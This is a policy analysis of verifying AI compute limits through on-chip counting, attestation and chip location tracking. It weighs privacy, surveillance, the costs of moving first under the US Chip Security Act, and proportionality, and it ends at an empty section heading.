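### Proving that a training run stayed below a limit

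A compute limit is the easiest rule to check without exposing secrets. Suppose that a developer must prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties. It used 10,000 chips, each of which performed 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. With flexHEG devices, the proof would work as follows:

1. The developer turns every chip off and on again to erase any earlier work. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
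2. During training, each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of all the sessions that could have contributed to the data, with the count for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds the list to its own. If a session appears on both lists, it keeps the higher count.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and gets 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
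6. It signs a statement that the model with a certain hash took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The verifier checks the signature.

In symbols, if c<sub>i</sub>(s) is the count that chip *i* holds for session *s*, then on receiving data from chip *j* it updates every entry to

c<sub>i</sub>(s) = max(c<sub>i</sub>(s), c<sub>j</sub>(s))

and the device signs only if the sum over all sessions is below the limit. The verifier learns the model's hash, the limit and the fact that the run stayed below it. It does not see the weights, the training data, the number of chips or the exact total. The parties would have to fix the limit in advance, so that the verifier could not narrow down the total with repeated questions.

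The devices need a separate count for each chip because chips send results back and forth, and a single running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. The true total is 3,000, but if each chip kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that separate counts would take only about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips.

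The count can still be too low, because it may miss work whose results a chip never passed on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. A more serious problem is that a developer could do part of the training elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as ordinary data. One defence Petrie and Aarne suggest is for an auditor to inspect the incoming data, perhaps by sampling it, and certify that people had produced it. This would make the count more reliable but reduce privacy somewhat, since the data might include customers' files or users' conversations.

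The alternative is to accept only data that already existed some months earlier. A hash recorded at the time can prove the data's age without anyone reading it. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and the delay is three months, a developer would need ten runs with nine waits between them to reach 10<sup>27</sup>, which would take at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.

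Two 2026 papers propose checking training without flexHEG devices by having a TEE repeat part of it. In one, *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the developer records hashes as it trains. To check a block of the run (some of the model's layers over some of the training steps), the TEE confirms that the saved data match the hashes and then repeats the calculation. It allows for small numerical differences and returns a pass or a fail, so nobody outside the TEE has to see the model.

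*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) adapts the idea to older chips without confidential computing. An ordinary GPU does most of the computation, while a separate TEE controls the official copy of the model and recomputes randomly chosen steps. If a result is too far off, training stops. Verification here directly benefits the people whose data is used, because it is meant to certify differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data.

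Random checks, like sampling chips from a factory, mainly catch repeated cheating. If the TEE rechecks 1% of steps, a developer who falsifies 300 steps has about a 95% chance of being caught, compared with 1% for a developer who falsifies only one.

### What the proof takes on trust

The signature in the last step is only as reliable as the chip's keys. Manufacturers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel put the keys into their chips and issue the certificates that authenticate them. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtained a chip's key, or could certify a new one, could produce a valid report about a computation that never happened. The analysis describes this as one of the hardest problems and adds that a treaty relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable. One possible remedy is to derive each key from tiny physical differences between chips, so manufacturers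 don't have to create or store it.

The measuring code also has to cover everything that matters. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI processing. A program can have the right hash and still behave differently if someone changes a setting that the hash leaves out. Attestation usually describes what a machine loaded when it started, so a later attack on the operating system may not show up. Confirming that the approved code is running also doesn't show whether the code is any good.

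The hardest gap to close is completeness. A developer could prove that one training run was small while conducting a larger one on chips that it never reported. Even a reported chip can hide work, because the software that manages a machine can start a second protected area that the first cannot see. If a data centre has *N* chips that each perform *v* operations per second, and a share *u* of their capacity is unaccounted for, a secret run reaches a threshold *T* after

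t = T / (uNv)

Gloria Z assumes a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. If 1% of the capacity is unaccounted for, a secret run using it would reach the threshold in about 116 days. If only 0.1% is unaccounted for, the run would take more than three years. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, however, that 0.1% would again be enough to reach the threshold in 116 days, so larger sites need more precise accounting.

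Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the operator collects signed records of everything its chips did, including when they were idle, and shows that the total matches the site's capacity. Power readings could provide a cross-check. A verifier could also demand a quick calculation that a chip can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory, which would make it harder for the operator to use that memory for something else.

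Complete verification raises a separate privacy problem, because proving that nobody ran a forbidden computation requires accounting for all the permitted ones. A weather service or drug company that shared the data centre would need records too, even though the rule was not aimed at it. Those records could be limited to "not AI training", but it would still have to run the measuring code.

### Weaknesses of confidential computing

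Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from malicious software and the cloud company's administrators, not from a hardware owner with laboratory tools. Someone with physical access may be able to tap the connections between components, disturb the chip so that it makes errors, or infer secrets from its power use and timing. Some attacks need only software and exploit the shortcuts that make processors fast.

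The attack can harm privacy or verification, depending on who carries it out. A cloud company that broke the protection could read its customers' models and their users' conversations. Under a treaty, the chip owner is the prover and already has the model, so it would be more interested in stealing the signing key to forge reports, or in reading the verifier's secret tests.

Assessments from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that the hardware is not yet secure enough. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the physical security of existing trusted execution environments (TEEs) was inadequate against operators whom the verifier does not trust. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved. Ansari noted in April 2026 that the industry generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of confidential computing.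 Ansari also reported, citing the 2025 flexHEG paper, that Nvidia's version did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, which includes all frontier training, though the company had indicated that a later generation would.

In June 2026 Gloria Z found that published attacks were numerous and that some broke the privacy of AI services built on the technology. Gloria Z did not consider these flaws a fundamental limit, however, and expected years of testing and more open designs to reduce them. All four assessments review existing research and expert opinion and do not test the latest chips, so they are better evidence that the problem persists than of how vulnerable any one product is.

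Commercial demand for privacy may help. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, have built AI services in which the user's device checks a signed report from the server before sending it anything. An auditor could make the same check. Gloria Z proposes that these services also attest that every request passes through safety filters and that the server logs how much computing it used. The auditor would then examine how the service handles conversations without reading them. The companies have good reason to convince customers that these protections work, but much less reason to pay for protection against a hostile state.

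### Do privacy and verification conflict?

Ansari writes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension", while Gloria Z calls the choice between them "perhaps a false dichotomy", and each is right about part of the problem.

Verification cannot be perfectly private, because a verifier who finds out whether a developer obeyed a limit has learned something about the developer. But a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, and in principle the verifier needs to learn nothing more. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, can show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else.

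The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs here is engineering. According to Gloria Z, using them to prove that a particular model produced an answer slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. Trusted hardware is much faster but has the weaknesses described above. Better cryptography or chips could narrow the gap.

Baker and colleagues point out that on-chip mechanisms can examine code and data directly, while outside monitors have to infer what a chip is doing, which leaves more room for error and evasion. Better verification need not mean less privacy, though, because a mechanism that can examine everything can still report very little. Privacy depends on how much information leaves the device and whether the owner can trust that nothing else does.

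Two difficulties would remain even with perfect cryptography. A proof about one computation cannot show that there is no second computer in another building, so someone has to gather information about the physical world. Some rules are also too vague to turn into a program. A device can check that a run used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but not that a model is "safe" or that its users mean well. For rules like these, people would have to look at the details. Petrie and colleagues suggest doing this in a supervised room from which the verifier's representative can take away only what they remember.

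If an automatic check wrongly flags a lawful workload, the developer may also have to reveal the workload to prove it is lawful. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the false alarm with a harmless example, but it may not always find one.

### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires some of the guarantees that deployers want. It applies to information about identifiable people, which organisations may collect only for a specific purpose. They must collect no more than they need and delete what they no longer need. Ansari cites researchers who expect the GDPR, particularly its rules on moving data between the EU and the United States, to complicate the monitoring of computing.

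The effect on privacy would vary greatly between mechanisms. Location checks and meters should raise few problems, because a company's chip count or the location of its data centre is not usually personal data. Prompts and conversations often are, and a hash of a conversation may be too if whoever holds it has a realistic way to link it to a person.

The two sets of rules could conflict over Cankaya and colleagues' network tap, which requires the deployer to keep the original traffic behind every hash. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. If a user had a conversation deleted, the deployer could no longer produce the original and might appear to be hiding something. The EU could pass a law requiring deployers to keep the data, since the right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations, but the law would have to be proportionate to its aim.

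A foreign government's order would not have the same effect, because under the GDPR only EU or member state law can create a legal obligation that justifies processing personal data. A European deployer that had to send personal data to the United States under an American export rule would need another legal basis and permission for the transfer. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an earlier arrangement for transfers to the United States, partly because of American surveillance programmes.

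European governments face limits too. National security is outside the GDPR, but in another 2020 case the court ruled that a state could not make telecoms companies hand all their customers' traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies. AI companies may not be in the same legal position, but the ruling suggests that a European law on bulk monitoring of conversations would face a serious challenge, while one limited to collecting yes-or-no compliance results would be much easier to defend.

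### Surveillance and expansion of purpose

Many governments have no comparable courts or data protection law to restrain them. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that verification could help a government watch its population and control what people do with AI. But they are unsure how much difference it would make, because authoritarian governments already have tools such as facial recognition and internet censorship. The agency that collected the information would also attract hackers, even if it never misused the information itself.

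Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance without it. This underrates the effort involved. A government that now has to pressure each company separately would find surveillance easier if every data centre already had measuring devices and a channel for reports.

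One safeguard is to monitor very few chips. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt ordinary processors and gaming cards, and note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They infer that this leaves less reason to fear widespread surveillance of the public. That holds for people's own computers, but not for their conversations with AI. A small number of data centres can serve many millions of users, so what the devices report matters more for privacy than how many chips have them.

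The number of monitored chips could also grow. If developers learn to train dangerous models on cheaper hardware, O'Gara and colleagues expect that regulators may have to reconsider the exemptions. They recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year, which could narrow the system where it overreaches or extend it to close loopholes.

Scher's list of ways to verify a ban on certain AI research shows how far verification could extend. It includes whistleblower rewards, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors, and offices where researchers may not bring their own devices. It also includes classifiers that read every prompt and answer to find people using AI for banned research. AI companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, so adding another category would be fairly easy. But running a model takes few chips, and Scher notes that the classifiers would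 give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters. A ban on research would therefore create pressure for much broader monitoring than a limit on large training runs.

Scher intends the automated tools to protect privacy by default and involve people only when necessary, but warns that without safeguards they could be used for political repression. Once a classifier reads every conversation, a government could use a software update to make it flag criticism of the government instead of AI research. Petrie and Aarne suggest rerunning improved classifiers on stored logs to find violations that earlier versions missed. This would deter cheating, but it would also let a future government search years of past activity for things that were legal at the time.

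Requiring several states to approve each update would make it harder for one government to change the devices on its own. That government could still order its companies to install separate monitoring software, and a group of repressive governments could approve the change together. The strongest technical protection is never to collect the content, because even if the law later changes, a government cannot extract conversations from a record that contains only chip-hours.

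Gloria Z suggests that the same technology could help people check on their government. An independent auditor could use attestation to confirm that a public agency's AI system was not carrying out surveillance. But the agency would have to give the auditor access, and a government that used AI for repression would probably refuse.

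## The cost of moving first

Even a government or company with no worries about foreign control, backdoors, secrecy or privacy might want somebody else to adopt verification first. First-mover cost is what it would lose by going ahead of the others. The loss has five parts:

- Lost sales. Customers who dislike monitored chips may buy from a supplier that does not monitor them.
- Compliance spending. Someone has to pay for firmware, servers, audits and staff.
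- Retaliation. A foreign government may punish the company or its home country. China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 was a mild example.
- Friction with allies. Friendly governments may resent checks on chips in their own data centres.
- Blame at home. If smuggling continues or the system breaks down, legislators will blame whoever adopted it.

The burdens of moving first fall early on identifiable firms, while the benefits arrive late and go to everyone. A chipmaker would have to write the firmware and reassure its customers in the first year. If smuggling then fell, the whole country would be a little safer, including rival companies that had done nothing, but nobody could identify the shipments that smugglers had decided not to send. A firm acting alone therefore has little reason to start. A government considering a treaty faces the same problem on a larger scale, and it also risks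 slowing its own AI development while its rivals continue theirs.

A law can remove part of the cost of moving first. If the United States makes Nvidia and its American competitor AMD comply on the same day, neither loses customers to the other. But both could still lose customers to the Chinese company Huawei, which the law does not bind, so a country that acts before others may still put its own companies at a disadvantage.

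### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a test of these costs, because it would make American chip designers verify where their exports are before any foreign competitor has to. Members of both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the copy of the congressional record on wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*).

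Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Its sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to the House version in late June. In mid-July, *Tech* (2026), an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate version would also include it, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position.

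On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. The bill would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the language comes from the Chip Security Act. The House could vote on the bill that week, after which it would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

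Huizenga's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out the scheme in detail. Negotiators softened at least one of the companion measures before December, so the final tracking rules may differ from it too. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exporters would then have to protect each covered chip with a "chip security mechanism". The definition includes three kinds:

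- Inspections. Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the approved site.
- Company attestations. A company with its headquarters in the United States, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. An American company must also show that it securely controls their operation, repair and disposal.
- Timing signals. A trusted landmark server measures how long each chip takes to answer.

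Attestation would suit an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia. A Malaysian company with the same chips could use attestation only if US officials judged the company reliable. Otherwise, it might have to accept inspectors or timing checks that its American competitor avoided. Even a mild rule could therefore cause friction with friendly countries.

The text exempts consumer chips, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and every chip inside the United States. Because of the last exemption, the United States would check chips abroad without submitting to checks at home. The Act is therefore evidence of what a supplier loses by checking its customers, but not of what a state would lose under a treaty that opened its own data centres to inspection.

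The bill's limit on kill switches is narrower than supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, states in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text says only that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a block on chips outside a permitted area). Officials would not have to require a kill switch, but the text does not plainly forbid them from doing so. Within two years of the law's passage, they would have to assess stronger mechanisms, which they could make compulsory up to two years later. A foreign buyer who feared a shutdown would want a clearer prohibition.

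### Compliance spending and lost sales

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade body, and other groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee objecting to the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reported that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. By March 2026 the SIA was calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

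The direct costs look small. Even the highest estimate for the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, while designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critical analysis of the bill from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS also lists the costs of audits, incident response plans, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff, but does not estimate them.

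The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act leaves out what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten extra employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. It also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year, the level at which the law treats such a cost as significant. But that finding covers only requests for information from companies that do not need an export licence. US budget law does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate, because no company has a right to the licence.

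Lost sales could matter far more than any of this. If a chipmaker sells *R* abroad each year, keeps a share *m* of it as profit, loses a share *s* of those sales because customers dislike verification, and spends *K* a year on the system, its yearly cost is

C = K + smR

Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion abroad, keeps half as profit and spends $12.5 million on landmark servers. Losing 0.25% of its foreign sales would cost another $12.5 million in profit, doubling the total cost. Losing 5% would cost $250 million in profit, 20 times as much as the servers. CSIS reports that chipmakers worry less about the technical cost than about their standing in countries that want suppliers to be neutral.

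CSIS predicts such losses. It expects governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for chips without American oversight. Suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit even if their technology were no better, because buyers would see it as less political. CSIS also thinks Beijing would use even limited tracking to argue that China and non-aligned countries should stop relying on American technology.

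CSIS supports the prediction with analogies to the Clipper chip and the F-35 instead of sales figures. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently reconsidered buying the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, partly because they worried about US control through its software. But its rising cost was also a reason, and control over how an aircraft works is closer to a kill switch than to a location check. Nvidia's customers also have fewer alternatives than governments, which can buy a European fighter instead of the F-35. Transformer describes Huawei as still far behind American chipmakers in quality and scale. Many buyers have paid smugglers for Nvidia's chips, which suggests that few of them would give the chips up over a timing signal.

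The prediction is more plausible over a longer period. Tracking could persuade a government to fund a domestic chipmaker that becomes a serious competitor ten years later. It would be hard to say how much of that loss came from tracking, because export bans and sudden changes in US policy also give the government reasons to fund its own chipmaker.

Huizenga's text goes some way towards meeting the industry's complaints.

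| Objection | Response in the June 2026 text | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The original bill allowed only 180 days, but redesigning a chip takes two to three years | A final rule after one year, based on techniques that already work; no compulsory physical changes to chips for location checks | Timing signals still need a global network of landmark servers |
| Some data centres have no internet connection | Inspections and attestations count as well | Inspections need more staff |
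| Foreign competitors would gain | Officials review foreign chips every year and can waive the rules | The conditions for a waiver are strict |
| The rules may conflict with foreign privacy laws | Officials must explain how the rules apply in those countries | An exporter may still have to satisfy two governments |

The waiver is the only one of these provisions aimed directly at the cost of moving first, but it would probably come after American companies had already lost customers. Officials would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that every other export-control power has failed to deal with foreign chips already on the market in sufficient volume. They would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

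### Is tracking feasible?

The SIA's doubts conflict with Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia privately called the measures feasible. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says Nvidia agrees that it can check locations with software.

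These accounts make it hard to defend the word "infeasible" for Nvidia's own chips. The SIA could still be right about smaller companies with older designs, or about the original six-month deadline. Its members may also have found it easier to raise technical objections than to say they feared losing foreign customers.

A company also has a reason to keep quiet about what it can do, because admitting that it can meet one requirement makes the next one easier to propose. In 2027, Foster intends to propose that advanced GPUs need a licence to operate, which someone would have to verify before a chip could connect. That would be an enforcement mechanism, whereas the Chip Security Act only requires reports. Cost estimates don't include this disadvantage of moving first.

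Some supporters of the Act have a commercial interest in it. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* backs the Act and expects location checks to become the main way of complying with it. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so a mandate would create a market for it. For companies like this, the benefits of verification are early and concentrated, which partly explains why the Act has commercial supporters as well as opponents. Other groups support it on security grounds. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that China has repeatedly used smuggled American chips to power its AI models and that the Act would make this harder.

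### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough assessment of the costs. It compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation could rely on satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or timing signals.

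CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing signals met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. For example, Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage a video tour or fake one with AI. CSET did not list company attestations, which Huizenga's text allows. An attestation is only as reliable as the method the company uses to locate its chips.

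The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, inspections and timing signals, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers. This consistency is good evidence that timing signals are the better buy, but they could still catch too few smugglers to justify their cost.

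CSET concludes that the government could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that verification would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, called the amount of smuggling that the added expense would deter "unknowable". That makes the cost hard to justify in advance, since deterrence may be the largest benefit.

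CSET advises the government on how to adopt location verification, without saying that it should. It says companies should at first choose their own methods, so that industry can test them before officials make any compulsory. One organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and for reporting any that are elsewhere. Otherwise the record could be lost, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the final user. CSET also says an independent company certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security should run the servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest if it had to report its own customers.

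This design could reduce the disadvantage of moving first. Chipmakers could share one set of servers, so no single brand would become known for reporting on its buyers. But it might not reassure foreign governments, because an American agency would certify the operator, and Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip it covers.

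### Blame for acting and for not acting

A location system records when it fails to confirm where a chip is. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been stolen. Huizenga's text would let officials require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chipmaker could then receive thousands of warnings, most of them false. If it dismissed one that turned out to be real, investigators would have written proof that it had been warned, which they would not have against a company that never checked.

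For years this gave chipmakers a reason not to look for diverted chips. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported. Outside estimates now suggest a large smuggling trade. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there. These estimates are uncertain because researchers have to infer the size of the undetected trade from the cases investigators have found.

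Huang gave up his earlier position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he told senators that he did, "regretfully", believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. The hearing dealt largely with Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore suspected of passing chips to China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia would cooperate with any inquiry.

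Both parties blamed Nvidia for doing too little. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott asking whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed the government for allowing Nvidia's sales. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee export controls.

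The hearing shows that waiting also carries political risk, which a scandal can quickly increase. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip measures gained momentum after news of Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang denies giving her sensitive information. The scandal made opposing location checks look worse than adopting a system that might not work well, though it did not make the checks cheaper or more accurate.

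### What voluntary adoption shows

Nvidia's optional monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, already offers something close to a location check. This supports Foster's account, since a company that sells such a tool can hardly think the basic idea is impossible. It also shows that Nvidia did not expect the tool to drive customers away, at least while they could refuse it.

The software is much weaker evidence that buyers accept verification. Huang did not say in his written testimony how many customers had installed it. Those who did may have wanted to find overheating chips, not to prove anything to the US government. Most importantly, the buyers who choose to install it are the ones with nothing to hide.

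Voluntary software can still help find smugglers if nearly all honest buyers use it, because refusing then becomes suspicious. Suppose 20 of a chipmaker's 1,000 customers are smugglers, and no smuggler installs the software. If 30% of the honest customers install it, 706 customers are left without it, and fewer than 3% of them are smugglers. If 95% of the honest customers install it, only 69 are left, and 29% of them are smugglers. Investigators could reasonably start with a list of 69 names, but they would learn very little from a list of 706.

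A chipmaker could reach such high levels of use by offering a discount, a longer warranty or faster delivery, or by making the software a condition of sale. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported in early December that Nvidia would make tracking compulsory for certain foreign clients. If so, Nvidia has begun to accept some of the cost of moving first, though under pressure from Congress and with a similar requirement coming for its American competitors.

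### Can verification widen the market?

Supporters reply that verification can be a selling point, because governments may allow more exports if it is in place. Some buyers may also want verification to detect theft or track equipment in several countries.

The sums can work out. Suppose that verification wins a share *g* of new sales. The chipmaker then gains overall if

(g − s)mR > K

and since K is small, almost everything depends on whether g is larger than s. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values an order of 1,700 advanced chips at $42.5 million. If half of that were profit, one additional order a year would bring in about $21 million, more than the highest estimate for the landmark servers.

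The AI Diffusion Framework came close to testing whether companies would accept location checks in return for more chips. According to rebuilding.tech, the Bureau of Industry and Security made one of its special authorisations depend on the buyer's ability to prove that its chips had stayed in the intended country, and named timing signals as an acceptable method. With this authorisation, a company in a middle-tier country could have bought 320,000 GPUs. The US government abandoned the framework before companies had to comply, so it never became clear how many would have accepted the checks.

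Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act does not guarantee looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The Commerce Department must include any recommendations for such changes in its reports to Congress, but it does not have to make any, and Congress does not have to act on them. CSIS opposes a mandate but would give buyers who volunteer for verification faster and simpler access to American technology. That offer would be more attractive than the Act's because buyers would know the reward before agreeing to the check.

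Proof of location would probably not open the Chinese market. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The ban would apply even to chips with a perfect location check. The argument that location checks would widen sales therefore depends on third countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where US officials worry that buyers will pass chips on.

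Even there, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. McGuire said that the bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences that already require the seller to identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access, but finds these conditions very difficult to check inside China, where shell companies can hide who really benefits. An exporting government that cares who uses a chip will not approve many more sales just because it knows where the chip is. It could learn more through remote attestation or metering, but the buyer would have to disclose more information.

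Customers who want security for themselves might prefer a less intrusive product. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one specialist describes systems that keep checking whether neighbouring systems are still there. The chips would not report their exact location, but a thief would have to move the whole group together to avoid notice. Owners could use this to protect expensive equipment even if no government required it.

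Licensing records would provide the best evidence for the selling-point argument. If it is right, buyers with verified chips should receive approval more often, or sooner, than similar buyers without them. If customers who gained no easier licence still paid extra for verification, or chose a verified chip over an otherwise identical one, that would show private demand. A rise in Nvidia's total exports would prove little, because demand for AI chips has been growing anyway.

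Huizenga's text could unintentionally produce a better comparison, because it allows officials to require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. If two similar countries had the same access to American chips, but only one had to accept timing signals, researchers could compare their orders before and after the rule took effect. A shift towards Huawei or a European supplier only in the country subject to the rule would support CSIS's prediction. If orders changed similarly in both countries, the fear of lost sales would be much harder to defend.

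## Disproportionality: is the burden too great for the risk?

Even if every country and chipmaker adopted verification on the same day, so that nobody had to move first, some would still object that it burdened them more than the risk justified. Unlike the objections about sovereignty or backdoors, this one does not depend on any single harm. A critic can find each burden tolerable but think that together they are too much to accept in order to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

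### The three tests of proportionality

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use proportionality to decide whether a government may restrict a right in pursuit of a legitimate aim. The measure must pass three tests:

- Suitability: it helps to achieve the aim.
- Necessity: no milder measure would achieve the aim as well.
- Balance: its benefits justify the burden it imposes.

In an early example from 1958, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down Bavaria's limit on the number of pharmacies. Bavaria had argued that fierce competition would tempt pharmacists to ignore safety rules. The court ruled that Bavaria could protect public health by regulating how pharmacists worked, without stopping qualified people from opening a pharmacy.

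Policymakers apply the tests more loosely than courts do, and no court could make the United States and China accept or reject a treaty. The tests are still useful because people who call verification disproportionate may mean that it would not work, that a less intrusive measure would be enough, or that the danger is too small to justify the burden. Evidence against one of these complaints may not affect the others.

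### Would verification reduce the risk?

Verification shows whether someone has broken a rule. It makes the world safer only if the rule prevents something dangerous and other states act on violations. Baker and colleagues stress that whether a technical rule, such as a limit on training operations, achieves its policy aim is a separate question from whether anyone can verify it. The share of the risk that verification removes, *r*, is roughly

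r = s × d × e

- s is the share of the risk that comes from activities the rule covers.
- d is the chance that verification detects a violation.
- e is the chance that the response stops the violation before it does harm.

If the rule covers half of the risk, verification catches 80% of violations and the response works half the time, verification removes a fifth of the risk. If the three values are 20%, 20% and 25%, it removes only 1%. Perfect hardware would raise that to just 5%, because most of the danger would lie outside the rule and most responses would fail. (Deterrence would add to these figures, since some states would comply for fear of detection.)

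A compute limit will probably cover a shrinking share of the risk. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>24</sup> in two years at the slow rate and 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the fast one. Regulators could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller data centres and more work that is harmless.

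Limits on training also do little once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The case for suitability is therefore strongest for the largest training runs, before any of them has produced a dangerous model.

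### Would milder measures do?

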